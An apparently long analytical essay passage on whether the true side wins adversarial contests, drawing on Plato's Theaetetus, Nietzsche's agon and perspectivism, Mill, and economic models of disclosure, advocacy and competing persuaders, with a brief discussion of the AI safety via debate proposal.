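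Myles Burnyeat argued in 1976 that the argument succeeds even with the qualifier. He reasoned that the doctrine is about everybody's beliefs, so if Protagoras grants that it is false for Socrates, he grants that it does not hold of Socrates's beliefs and therefore does not hold of everybody's. Gail Fine objected that this confuses what is true in someone's world with what is true of it. If a man dreams that nobody is dreaming, that is true in his dream, but he is still dreaming.

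Erginel accepts that Burnyeat's step is less straightforward than Burnyeat made it look, but thinks Protagoras is in trouble anyway. If the doctrine is true only for those who believe it, Protagoras has told us something about himself and given nobody else a reason to agree. He could answer that he is only trying to change how things seem to us, but then he has stopped offering reasons. If the doctrine is simply true, man is not the measure of everything. The exceptions would include not only the doctrine but every application of it, such as the claim that the wind is cold for Socrates if and only if he believes it is.

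The reply that restores the qualifier also creates a practical problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it confines each person to a private world of sensations and judgments that nobody else can dispute. This makes discussion impossible, along with much of the teaching Protagoras charged for.

Castagnoli (2004), in *Protagoras refuted*, argues that the argument only makes the doctrine untenable for Protagoras himself under questioning, and that Socrates is not trying to prove it absolutely false. According to a review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2011), Castagnoli later reached a similar conclusion about the other ancient self-refutation arguments he studied: they stop an opponent from consistently defending a position, but do not show that it is false.

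If Castagnoli is right, a claim can lose a contest for reasons unrelated to its truth. Nobody could win a debate by defending "I am asleep", although it is true of most people every night. Protagoras might likewise lose to Socrates whether or not his doctrine was true, and his defeat would then fail Nozick's test. Socrates admits that if Protagoras could stick his head out of the ground, he would probably show that they had both been talking nonsense, then sink down and run off. Burnyeat thought it significant that this Protagoras does not stay to defend his words.

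### Better beliefs instead of truer ones

Before the self-refutation argument, Socrates makes up a long speech in which Protagoras defends himself. Protagoras first complains that Socrates questioned Theaetetus, who was hardly more than a boy, and got him to contradict himself. This refutes Protagoras, he says, only if the boy gave the answers Protagoras would have given. He also asks Socrates not to confuse scoring points with serious argument. A speaker who is scoring points may trip his opponent up as often as he can, but in serious argument he should help the opponent to his feet and point out only the mistakes that are the opponent's own.

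These rules would suit a contest meant to find the truth, but it is not obvious why a relativist should want them. *Refutation and Relativism in Theaetetus 161-171* argues that Plato deliberately made the speeches for Protagoras sound Socratic, because a relativist cannot defend his theory against refutation.

The speech then explains how some people can be wiser than others if nobody believes anything false. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and the opposite to a healthy one. The sick man is not ignorant, and his belief is as true as the healthy man's, but the healthy man's condition is better. A doctor uses drugs to change the worse condition into the better one, and a teacher does the same with words. The resulting beliefs are "better than the others, but in no wise truer". Similarly, a good orator gets a city to see beneficial things, rather than harmful ones, as just.

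On this account, a contest of arguments could be worth holding even if neither side's claim was truer, because we could judge it by whether listeners were better off with the beliefs they took away. But someone has to say what counts as better. A patient can presumably tell whether he prefers his food after the cure, but it is less clear that a city can judge whether it has improved. Keeling (2020) notes in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions* that the example of the orator suggests an objective standard. By such a standard, two orators who disagree about which policy will benefit the city are again making incompatible claims.

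Socrates uses judgments about the future against Protagoras. Cities make laws for their future benefit and often fail to achieve it. A man may expect to develop a fever while his doctor expects that he won't, and they cannot both be right. Theodorus agrees that it would be ridiculous to suppose that the man will turn out feverish to himself but not to the doctor.

Predicting an experience takes skill, even when the person who has it is the final judge of what it is like. A guest knows best whether he is enjoying a dinner, but unless he has learned to cook, the cook can better predict whether he will enjoy it. Protagoras could not easily dismiss this skill, because he used to insist that nobody could predict better than he could which arguments would persuade a court. Socrates remarks that nobody would have paid Protagoras's high fees otherwise.

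The argument is strong because it does not rely on a standard that Protagoras rejects. If the guest expects in the morning to hate the dinner and then loves it that evening, his own pleasure, of which he is supposed to be the measure, shows that his earlier belief was wrong. Keeling quotes David Sedley's description of this argument as the "decisive knockout blow against Protagoras", and reports that recent scholars think highly of it, while many find fault with the self-refutation argument. Socrates is more cautious, conceding that it is harder, and perhaps impossible, to prove people wrong about what they feel at the moment.

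### Disagreement without a mistake

If Socrates is right to make that concession, there may be disputes in which neither person is mistaken. Philosophers call these faultless disagreements, and their usual examples are matters of taste. When one person says a dish is delicious and another says it isn't, they seem to disagree, but we may be reluctant to say that either is wrong. If each only means "delicious to me", however, the disagreement disappears, as it did with the wind.

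*Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras* (MacFarlane 2024) describes several ways to understand the case of the wind. Anna may mean that the wind is cold-to-Anna, while Ben means that it is warm-to-Ben. Those are different claims, so both can be true even if truth is not relative.

But Anna and Ben may instead be judging the same claim, that the wind is cold, which is true relative to Anna but not to Ben. A moderate relativist holds that a judgment is accurate if it is true relative to the person who makes it. Anna must then admit that Ben's judgment is accurate too, which leaves them little to argue about. A radical relativist holds that accuracy also depends on who is assessing the judgment. Anna and Ben should then each regard the other's judgment as inaccurate, even though Anna knows that the wind feels warm to Ben.

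Under radical relativism, Anna and Ben really do disagree, but a judge has nothing to discover. A judge who feels cold will decide for Anna, and one who feels warm will decide for Ben. Each verdict will be correct for the judge who gives it, so Anna and Ben will learn only whether their judge feels cold or warm.

MacFarlane does not think Protagoras was a radical relativist. He finds that the text best fits either moderate relativism or the view that Anna and Ben are making different claims, and he doubts that Plato could have distinguished these two views.

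### Questions of value

A contest of arguments can therefore track truth only if both sides dispute the same claim and the verdict does not determine whether that claim is correct. Anna and Ben fail the first condition if each is only saying how the wind feels to them. The assembly fails the second if its vote makes a law just. The dispute about the fever meets both conditions. So does a dispute at noon about whether a guest will enjoy his dinner, even though only the guest's own pleasure can settle it. Meeting both conditions does not make the true side likely to win, since the patient may still believe a smooth talker over his doctor.

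Researchers who hold debates about short stories meet both conditions by asking questions that the text answers. It is harder to say whether questions of value meet them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed AI debate, wanted AI systems to learn complex human goals and preferences, for which the final standard seems to be human judgment. In their proposal, a human decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

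"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. How long a passport takes doesn't depend on what the judge thinks, but whether Bali would be the better vacation depends partly on the tastes of the traveller, who may also be the judge.

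If the better vacation were simply whichever one the traveller chose at the end of the debate, the choice could not be wrong, even if the winning debater had relied on flattery. Irving and his coauthors do not treat a person's immediate judgment as final. They proposed debate because people who are asked to judge directly can fail when a task is too complicated for them, apart from the ordinary errors they make. Their proposal makes sense only if people can be wrong about what serves their own goals, as Plato's guest can be wrong about the dinner.

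A debate could then help the traveller find out what they would choose if they knew more. But two travellers might still choose differently after hearing everything relevant. A debate could at best help each of them learn where they would rather go, and there might be no answer to which place is simply better.

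## Did Nietzsche think that truth emerges from contest?

In 1872 Friedrich Nietzsche, then a classics professor at the University of Basel, wrote an essay praising the Greek love of contest. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he argued that the more "eyes" we bring to bear on a thing, the more complete our idea of it will be. Nietzsche does not say in either work that truth emerges when many points of view compete, though the two works together seem to suggest it.

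### A contest without a final winner

Nietzsche never published his essay "Homer's Contest". It was one of five prefaces to unwritten books that he sent to Cosima Wagner, the composer's wife, at the end of 1872. Wilson (2005) reports in *Nietzsche's Early Political Thinking* that she noticed "signs of clumsy abruptness" in them.

Nietzsche's essay "Homer's Contest" begins with Greek cruelty. Alexander the Great had the feet of a brave enemy pierced, tied him alive to a chariot and dragged him about, as Achilles had done with Hector's corpse. Greek cities that won a battle might kill all the men of the losing side and sell the women and children. Nietzsche thought that the Greeks achieved what they did by giving these impulses a better outlet, and that suppressing them would not have worked.

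Nietzsche found his idea of contest in the poet Hesiod, who describes two goddesses called Eris, or Strife. One brings war. The other makes potters envy potters, and makes a poor man hurry to plant his fields when he sees a rich neighbour. The bad Eris leads to a struggle to the death, and the good one to a contest, in which people try to outdo their rivals without destroying them.

Rivals also keep each other within limits. Nietzsche explains the Greek practice of ostracism, by which citizens sent a leading man into exile, as a way to keep the contest going. He admits that it later served to remove politicians who might attempt a coup, but he thinks its original purpose was to stimulate everyone else. When the Ephesians banished Hermodorus, they declared, "Amongst us, nobody should be the best". An unbeatable man discourages his rivals and may also ruin himself. After his victory at Marathon,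 the general Miltiades had no equal in Athens. He used the city's money to pursue a private grudge and died in disgrace.

Individual contests have winners, but Siemens (2021), in *Agonal Perspectives on Nietzsche's Philosophy of Critical Transvaluation*, emphasizes that Nietzsche's agon rules out both conclusive victory and the destruction of the opponent, so the contestants can always meet again. This would be an odd way to search for truth. If a speaker wins every debate because he is right, a city that exiles him to revive the debate gives up the correct answers he would have provided. Nietzsche values contests for what they do for the contestants and their city, including the music and drama they inspire, and these benefits don't depend on true claims winning.

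Nietzsche even tells a story in which a contest hides the truth. Someone asked an opponent of Pericles which of the two was the better wrestler. He replied that whenever he threw Pericles, Pericles denied having fallen and persuaded the people who had seen him fall. Nietzsche calls this exchange "very typical" and does not object that the spectators were deceived. He also attributes the philosopher Xenophanes's attack on Homer to a desire to take Homer's place, without asking whether the criticisms were right.

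Nietzsche does give contests a judicial role in some of his notes. Pearson (2018), in *Nietzsche on the Sources of Agonal Moderation*, quotes one where Nietzsche describes the contest as a "struggle before a tribunal" and another where Nietzsche says contests determine whether the contestants have a right to their claims. But the contestants are claiming to be the best, and Pearson takes the contest to measure how well each artist can win over an audience. Nietzsche saw that this makes the audience important, and wrote that a contest among artists presupposes the right public.

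### What keeps the rivals within bounds

If every contestant wants to be supreme, something has to stop them from cheating or killing each other. Lawrence Hatab and William Connolly, who use Nietzsche to develop a theory of democracy, think that respect does this. In their view, we become who we are by struggling against opponents, so we have reason to want able ones, and even to help weaker rivals reach our level. Siemens and Bonnie Honig think instead that the contestants restrain each other. Each would dominate if he could, but none is strong enough. They rely on Nietzsche's remark that the Greeks wanted "a second genius" as protection against the first.

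Pearson objects to both accounts. In his earlier work, Siemens argued that rivals stay in balance because they judge themselves equally strong, though each still aims at supremacy. Pearson asks how this judgment could restrain them if it leaves their aims unchanged, since two duellists may know they are evenly matched and still try to kill each other. In *Human, All Too Human*, Nietzsche does describe enemies who recognize each other as equals, but they restrain themselves by giving up the fight and negotiating. His competing artists, by contrast, each think themselves superior. Their actual abilities are about equal, which stops any of them from dominating, and Nietzsche considers it lucky when several geniuses appear at once.

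Pearson objects to the respect account because Nietzsche's early writings give other reasons for self-restraint. A Greek who had too much good fortune feared the envy of the gods and sacrificed some of it. A young athlete competed for the glory of his city, and love of the city kept his ambition in check. Pearson concludes that the limits came partly from evenly matched rivals and partly from loyalty to the community and its religion. He acknowledges that Hatab and Connolly rely mainly on Nietzsche's later works, which may support their reading better.

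Siemens still holds that we should explain restraint by the relations between contestants, not by their attitudes. Pearson seems to be right about the essay itself, which mentions both the second genius and the athlete's devotion to his city. But none of these restraints favours the side that is right. Two equally skilled speakers can restrain each other whichever of them is telling the truth, and a speaker devoted to his city may lie for it.

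### More eyes

The passage about eyes comes from the third essay of the *Genealogy*, section 12. Boddicker (2021), in *Knowledge (Erkenntniss) and Affect in Nietzsche*, argues that its main target is Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that we see things correctly only when our desires and feelings subside. Schopenhauer wrote that love and hatred falsify our judgment, because we see only faults in our enemies and only merits in our favourites.

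Nietzsche replies that an eye that looked in no particular direction would see nothing. He holds that we always know things from a standpoint shaped by our interests and feelings, a view now called perspectivism. His remedy for a partial view is to add other partial views. The more feelings we draw on in considering a matter, he says, the more complete our "objectivity" will be. He defines objectivity as the ability to control one's "pro and contra" and to shift them in and out. Schopenhauer would have us calm down before judging an enemy, whereas Nietzsche would have us add his friends' view of him to our own and use what both reveal.

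This resembles the Sophists' practice of arguing both sides, but it takes place in one person's mind, neither side has to defeat the other, and no judge gives a verdict.

Scholars disagree about how much the passage implies. In *Nietzsche's affective perspectivism as a philosophical methodology*, Alfano counts only one use of "perspectivism" in the works Nietzsche published or authorized, but 39 passages that use "perspective" or a related word.

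On the most radical reading of Nietzsche, truth itself is relative to a perspective. Alfano attributes versions of this reading to Alexander Nehamas and to Arthur Danto, who took Nietzsche to count a claim as true if it works. Like Protagoras's doctrine, this view seems to need an exception for itself.

Hales (2020), in *Nietzsche's Epistemic Perspectivism*, proposes a solution. The claim that everything true is possibly true allows some things to be necessarily true. Similarly, the claim that everything true is true in some perspective allows some things to be true in all perspectives, and perspectivism could be one of them. Hales also treats a perspective as a way of forming beliefs, such as scientific practice, rather than a set of beliefs. People can therefore be wrong by the standards of their own perspective, which Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things did not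 seem to allow. Hales's proposal makes the radical reading consistent, but it doesn't show that Nietzsche held that view.

Maudemarie Clark and Brian Leiter read Nietzsche more modestly. In their reading, he thought that our knowledge depends on our interests, but that some views are better than others and ordinary claims can be simply true. Knoll writes in *Nietzsche's Perspectivism as an Epistemological and Meta-Ethical Position* that Clark's Nietzsche rejects only the idea that truth means matching a reality beyond anything we could experience. Knoll defends a similar position and points out that Nietzsche accused Plato of standing truth on her head, which would be a strange complaint if Nietzsche thought there was no truth.

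Four sections after the passage about eyes, Nietzsche gives an example that supports the modest reading. In the witch trials, neither the most perceptive and humane judges nor the witches themselves doubted that the witches were guilty, "and yet there was no guilt". If truth were relative to a perspective, we would expect him to say that the witches were guilty from the perspective of their time. A defender of the radical reading could answer that he is only speaking from his own perspective, since he says in the same section that the old religious perspective no longer binds us. But he offers the trials as proof that feeling guilty does not make a person guilty, and the plainest reading of this is that everyone involved was wrong.

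Ken Gemes doubts that the passage is about knowledge. He thinks Nietzsche wanted to cure readers whose drives had been repressed, and was telling them to express as many of their drives as possible. On this reading, Nietzsche attacked Schopenhauer's ideal of objectivity because people who distrusted the passions valued it so highly. Boddicker agrees that health was Nietzsche's main concern, but notes that the passage addresses its readers "particularly as knowers". He thinks it recommends a method of inquiry. Our feelings lead us to adopt moral views, often without our noticing, so we can find out why we hold those views by attending to the feelings.

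Hales suggests that Nietzsche also had a method for gaining understanding, which a person could use without accepting that truth is relative. Hales quotes the Uruguayan poet Eduardo Galeano, who wrote that the Church calls the body a sin, science calls it a machine, advertising calls it a business, and the body calls itself a fiesta. Each view is incomplete, and a person who appreciates all four understands the body better than someone who picks one. Hales adds that false models can help too. The London Underground map distorts the city, but a tourist will find the way more easily with it than with an accurate map. This is a plausible account of understanding, but by its standard a useful view has merit whether or not it is true.

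### Joining contest and perspective

Some interpreters connect the early essay with Nietzsche's later philosophy. Acampora (2003) relates Nietzsche's studies of Homer to his own practice of philosophy. Hatab links perspectivism to democratic politics, arguing that if no standpoint is final, a political decision is the outcome of a contest of speeches and votes, and the losers can try to reverse it next time. Siemens takes the agon as a model for how Nietzsche criticizes European morality. He thinks it explains Nietzsche's combative style, which others have dismissed as mere rhetoric or out of control.

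On this reading, an opponent can contribute to knowledge. A person may find it hard to take up a standpoint he dislikes, but a rival who holds it will keep reminding him of it. The reading also explains why Nietzsche would want his opponents to survive.

However, the interpreters had to build much of the connection themselves. Siemens acknowledges that Nietzsche rarely mentions the agon explicitly in his published works and never promoted it as he did the will to power. Knoll dates Nietzsche's first use of the language of perspective to 1882, ten years after the essay. Even if we accept the connection, it doesn't show that contest favors truth. Hatab's voters decide what a government will do, and they may choose badly. According to Pearson, Acampora also stresses that contestants revise the standards of excellence during the contest. If debaters can change what counts as a good argument,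 they may change it for the worse.

### Socrates and the Sophists

Nietzsche's most direct discussion of arguing to win is in "The Problem of Socrates", a chapter of *Twilight of the Idols* (1889). Before Socrates, he claims, respectable Greeks distrusted people who displayed their reasons. He regards Socrates's dialectic as a weapon for people who have no other. It leaves the opponent to prove that he is not an idiot, and makes him furious and helpless. Nietzsche wonders whether Socrates, a man of low birth, used it to take revenge on the nobles he questioned. But he thinks Socrates fascinated the Athenians because he had discovered a new kind of contest, or agon, and was its first fencing master.

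The chapter explains why people might have enjoyed these contests and why Socrates kept winning them, without appealing to the truth of his conclusions. This does not show that his conclusions were false, because someone can argue out of resentment and still be right. Nietzsche also denies that anyone could competently judge the value of life. He says that the living cannot because they are a party to the dispute, and that the dead cannot either.

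Nietzsche criticised Socrates, but his published works mention Socrates' rivals, the Sophists, only about ten times. Thomas Brobjer, relying on these works and on records of Nietzsche's reading, finds the references incoherent. He attributes them to a passing enthusiasm for a book Nietzsche had recently read, apparently Victor Brochard's 1887 study of the Greek sceptics. Joel Mann and Getty Lustila, who also use the unpublished notes, argue that Nietzsche owed the Sophists a great deal.

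*Thus Spoke… Friedrich Nietzsche on the Sophists* (2025) sides with Mann, mainly because of Nietzsche's lectures at Basel. In the 1870s Nietzsche was already telling students that the Sophists had raised Greek education to a higher level, and that Protagoras promised to teach people to argue against a geometer without knowing geometry. His interest is therefore unlikely to have begun with a book published in 1887. The lectures are weaker evidence that the Sophists influenced him deeply, because a professor of classics would have lectured on them anyway. The article suggests that he wrote so little about them because almost none of their own work survives.

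*Thus Spoke… Friedrich Nietzsche on the Sophists* quotes in full a late note that shows more clearly what Nietzsche admired in the Sophists. He writes that they set the moral judgments of different places side by side and saw that "every morality can be dialectically justified". He concludes that there is no "good in itself", and that it is fraudulent to speak of truth in this area. He thus credits the Sophists with seeing that skilled arguers can defend any moral code equally well. If so, winning a moral debate is no evidence that the winner's code is right. But Nietzsche's conclusion doesn't follow from this premise, since people might be able to argue well for every answer to a question that has only one correct answer.

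### Choosing a winner or keeping several views

Nietzsche's method of many eyes accumulates views and may keep all of them, whereas a contest that ends in a verdict keeps only one. The witch trials show this difference.

Suppose a village has accused a woman of killing a cow by magic. A court has to select between two answers, that she did it or that she didn't, and if it decides correctly, the accusation should no longer affect what happens to her. A historian who wants to understand the case has reason to accumulate perspectives. She can learn from the owner's anger, the priest's doctrine, the accused woman's own belief that she is a witch, and a vet's opinion that the cow died of disease. The accusation is false, but the historian can't explain the trial without understanding why people believed it.

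A historian and a court would each do badly with the other's method. A historian who kept only the vet's opinion would know what killed the cow, but not why the village blamed a woman. A court that gave every view some weight might convict her, because everyone except the vet believes she is guilty. More eyes help the court only if some of them can see evidence that the others have missed. An opposing advocate would help for the same reason, but in the trials Nietzsche describes, both the judges and the accused believed in witchcraft, and an advocate who shared that belief might not have challenged it.

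Nietzsche's "objectivity" is closer to the historian's work. It could still help a court that gathered many views before choosing between them, but he does not say how to make that choice. He was also wary of the feeling of having won. In a passage of *Human, All Too Human* that Hales quotes, he says that knowledge gives pleasure partly because we become victors over older ideas, "or at least believe ourselves to be".

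Section 634 of the same book comes closest to saying that truth emerges from contest. Nietzsche writes there that the methodical search for truth arose from ages in which convictions were at war. Because each person cared about being right, people gradually looked for principles for testing rival claims and settling the quarrel. On this account, contests can serve the truth indirectly and over a long time, by giving people a reason to develop better tests. Nietzsche does not claim that the true side usually won before those tests existed.

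## Under what conditions should the true side win?

Aristotle thought that true claims are, as a rule, easier to prove, and the English poet John Milton had even more confidence in them. In 1643 Parliament banned printing books without a licence. Milton urged Parliament to reverse the ban in *Areopagitica* (1644), asking "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He thought that truth needs no help from censors, and that refuting a falsehood is the surest way to suppress it.

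Milton does not explain why truth should win. Much depends on what counts as a free and open encounter, and his would have excluded Catholicism, which he was not willing to tolerate. His readers therefore could not have used free debate to find out whether the Catholics were right.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of free discussion in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), but he did not believe that truth always wins. He calls the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down every time. He thinks truth's only real advantage is that people tend to rediscover it, until it reappears at a time when it can survive. This might take centuries, and some errors also keep coming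 back.

Mill defends discussion mainly by arguing that we could be wrong. An opinion we silence may be wholly or partly true, and we can rely on our own opinions only if everyone has had the chance to refute them. He adds a separate argument for when the accepted opinion is entirely true. People who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it, and then what it means, so they benefit from hearing a challenge whichever side wins. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", he writes. He thinks they should hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them, and that if no one does, someone should invent the best arguments such people could have made.

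Mill also thought that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, but that it benefits calmer bystanders with no stake in the dispute. He thought truth had a chance only to the extent that every side of it found advocates who could get a hearing. Since the 1980s, economists have tried to state conditions like these precisely.

### What a rival adds

Economists usually model adversarial argument as a game between parties who each want a particular decision from a judge, whatever the facts are. In the simplest models, the parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Economists then look for an equilibrium, where no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and ask how much the judge learns there.

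*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) introduces its subject with a salesman whose chart shows that one model of furnace has a lower lifetime cost. Suppose the chart lists his furnace at $16,000 to buy and run and a rival's at $17,500, but leaves out repairs. His model is equally likely to need no repairs or to need a $3,000 repair after a few years, which would raise its cost to $19,000. If it does need the repair, a customer who trusts the chart will pay $1,500 too much. A rival with the repair records will gladly show them to the customer, who will then buy the cheaper furnace.

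A sceptical customer may not need the rival. She can reason that the salesman would have shown her the repair records if his furnaces had needed no repairs, so they must have needed some. The same reasoning works when there are many possible repair costs. The salesman with the lowest cost will reveal it. The one with the second-lowest will then reveal his too, because otherwise customers will assume it is higher. This continues until only the salesman with the highest cost is left, and he gains nothing by revealing it. Economists call this unravelling.

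Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, compared these two protections. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want. The customer must know, for example, that repair records exist. If the judge lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition is not enough in general. But it can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the judge is trying to benefit the parties.

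The furnace example shows how a rival can replace a customer's scepticism. In the table, a trusting customer buys the salesman's furnace unless somebody proves that it needs the repair. A sceptical customer takes into account what each party would have wanted to hide. In the last two rows, the salesman and the rival each have only a 50% chance of having the records, independently of each other, and neither can prove that he doesn't have them.

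| Customer | Chance that each party has the records | Picks the cheaper furnace, salesman alone | Picks the cheaper furnace, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Sceptical | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trusting | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Sceptical | 50% | 75% | 75% |

When records are often missing, silence is harder to interpret. A sceptical customer who hears nothing about repairs from a lone salesman can be only two-thirds sure that her furnace needs a repair, because the salesman may not know. The rival helps the trusting customer in both cases. He doesn't improve the sceptical customer's choices in either, although he sometimes makes her more certain.

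The rival also doesn't need to prove much. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied speakers who address the judge in turn and can prove only some of what they know. They found that a judge who knows only that the speakers want different decisions can reach the full truth with little proof, because someone will always have a reason to correct a mistaken inference. Suppose the salesman claims that his furnace never needs repairs. The rival may be unable to prove what it will cost over its lifetime, but he could refute the claim with a single large repair bill, which would exist only if the claim were false.

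*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested a related prediction in the laboratory. It compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two competitors revealed more in total than the single sender.

### Why pay someone to take a side?

The discussion so far has assumed that the parties already have their evidence or lack it, but usually somebody has to go and look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may search harder than a neutral investigator, even though the latter has no reason to hide anything.

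Their argument applies when nobody can observe how hard an investigator looked for evidence, so his pay can depend only on the decision that follows. Suppose a city can widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. It will widen the road if it sees evidence only for widening, and close it if it sees evidence only for closing. If it sees evidence for both or for neither, it will leave the road alone. The city can't reward an investigator for recommending no change, because he could then earn his fee without looking for evidence. It therefore pays him only if the road changes.

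Suppose that a search for either kind of evidence succeeds 40% of the time. An investigator who makes one search has a 40% chance of being paid. If he makes both, he is paid only when exactly one succeeds, which happens 48% of the time, so the second search adds just eight percentage points. If he has already found evidence for widening the road, looking for evidence against it can only cost him his fee.

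Now suppose the city hires one advocate for widening the road and another for closing it, and pays each only if his own side wins. An advocate who doesn't search will never be paid. One who does has a 24% chance of being paid, because he has a 40% chance of finding something and there is a 60% chance that his opponent doesn't. If a search costs $100, the neutral investigator needs a fee of $1,250 to make the second search worthwhile, while each advocate needs only about $417. On average, the city would pay the investigator $600 and the two advocates $200 in total.

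The disadvantage is that an advocate who finds evidence for the other side will want to hide it, so the city relies on his opponent to find it independently. The case for advocates would also be much weaker if the city could reward investigators directly for the evidence they bring, regardless of its decision.

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) gives a different reason to prefer partisans. It compares an adversarial procedure, in which the arbitrator listens to the two parties, with an inquisitorial one, in which he investigates for himself. Shin assumes that the arbitrator's own investigation would leave him as well informed, on average, as the parties. Shin still finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, because it lets the arbitrator decide who has to prove what.

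In the furnace example, suppose the salesman has a 90% chance of having the repair records and the rival has a 20% chance. If neither produces them, the customer should suspect the salesman, because he probably had them, and there is an 89% chance that his furnace needs the repair. If she puts the burden of proof on him, she will choose the cheaper furnace 95% of the time. If she instead looked for the records herself, with a 55% chance of success (the average of the two parties' chances), and guessed when she failed, she would be right about 78% of the time. The advantage comes from knowing which party was more likely to have the evidence. In this simplified case, it disappears if each party also has a 55% chance.

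Parties who select their evidence can still mislead. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that estimates the truth from the most favourable piece of evidence on each side with a neutral inquisitor who averages everything he finds. The parties are better informed, but the inquisitor is impartial, and neither method is always more accurate. Presumably the court does badly when a few results are wildly wrong, because partisans will pick those results.

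### Biased jurors and selected evidence

The suspicious customer had to reason about why the salesman was silent. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) found in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* that jurors who do not reason this way and are also prejudiced still reach the decision they would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho 2001) describes their set-up. Gathering evidence is like flipping a biased coin whose true chance of heads is *p*. Heads favour the plaintiff and tails the defendant. Each side pays for its own flips and shows the jury only the favourable ones, but the jury naively treats what it sees as a random sample. The jury's prejudice works as if it had seen some flips before the trial. If those were two heads and eight tails, it would start by putting *p* at 20%.

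Selection does little harm here because the truth affects what evidence costs. If *p* is 60%, the plaintiff needs fewer than two flips on average to get a head, while the defendant needs two and a half to get a tail. Let *h* and *t* be the heads and tails in the jury's mind, including the imaginary ones from before the trial. The jury's estimate is then *h*/(*h* + *t*). Each side keeps flipping until another favourable result would cost as much as it is worth. If the sum at stake is *S* and each flip costs *c*, they stop when

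*S* × *t*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/*p* for the plaintiff, and

*S* × *h*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/(1 − *p*) for the defendant.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *h*/*t* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury's estimate equals *p* whatever its initial prejudice. For example, if *p* is 60% and the stake is 125 times the cost of a flip, the jury ends with 18 heads and 12 tails, including those it began with. If it began with two heads and eight tails, the plaintiff will show it 16 heads and the defendant four tails. If it began with five of each, they will show it 13 heads and seven tails. The plaintiff spends more when the jury is prejudiced against it, but the jury's estimate is 60% in both cases.

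The condition that both sides produce evidence matters. Suppose the jury begins as though it had seen five heads and 20 tails. Its first estimate is still 20%, but it holds that view more firmly. The defendant can now save his money by producing no evidence, and the plaintiff will stop when the jury's estimate reaches about 48%, short of the true 60%.

### What happens when claims cannot be verified

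All of these results rely on the speakers having some kind of proof. Suppose the furnace sellers have no records and can only talk. If certain words made customers more likely to buy a seller's furnace, he would use them whether or not it needed repairs, and so would his rival. A customer who understands this will learn nothing from either of them, however much they disagree. Talk can carry some information when a speaker's interests partly match the judge's, but each of these sellers wants the sale regardless of what is best for the customer.

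Forgery would be just as damaging to Froeb and Kobayashi's jury. If either side could fake a favourable coin flip for the same price, heads and tails would cost the same whatever the truth was, and the jury would estimate 50% in every case. The true side wins in these models only because supporting a true claim is easier or cheaper.

In the debate about the spy Pashkov, the judge could verify the debaters' quotations but not their interpretations of them.

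### What happens when both sides prefer silence

Opponents may also share interests. If a heat pump would be cheaper than either furnace, neither seller has a reason to mention it. The customer may learn which furnace is cheaper and still make the wrong purchase.

Rivals can even withhold facts that they would both gain by revealing. In *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies that each sell one drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of being right for any given consumer, independently of the other. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to suit them. Each company can reveal exactly whom its drug suits, or reveal nothing.

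If both companies reveal nothing, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both reveal everything, each sells to 34%, because more of the cautious consumers buy. But a company that reveals while its rival stays silent sells to only 20%, and the rival sells to 40%, since everyone who learns that the first drug is wrong for them thinks better of the second. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. If the two merged, the new company would reveal everything, so in this case competition leaves consumers knowing less.

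Gentzkow and Kamenica found the exact condition that prevents competition from revealing less than collusion. Whatever has been revealed so far, each party must be able to add, by itself, the information needed to reach any more informative outcome that the parties could produce together. If collusion would reveal more, at least one party must be better off under it, and that party will supply the missing information if it can do so alone. The condition holds if each company can commission trials that compare both drugs, and consumers then learn at least as much from competing companies as from merged ones. It fails if each company can test only its own drug. In more complicated cases, the condition guarantees only that competition is not strictly less informative than collusion, because the two may reveal different things.

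The result is stronger when interests are purely opposed. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, analyze contests in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, such as lobbying for and against a climate bill. Each side chooses which studies to commission and cannot hide the results. They find that in nearly all such contests, every equilibrium reveals the whole truth. Either side could commission a conclusive study, so neither will accept less than that study would give it on average. If the judge would otherwise remain in doubt, at least one side can gain by commissioning a study that sometimes comes close to proof.

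Whether the true side should win depends on what studies are available. Ravindran and Cui found that if the parties can choose from only a very limited set of studies, adding an opponent can reduce what the judge learns. But one imperfect kind of study may be enough if each side can repeat it as often as it likes.

### What happens when evidence is expensive

Revealing evidence can expose secrets to competitors or cost money, since lawyers have to sort through documents. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show that in these cases an extra party can leave the judge worse off, even if that party opposes an existing one. They present this as a qualification to arguments like Shin's.

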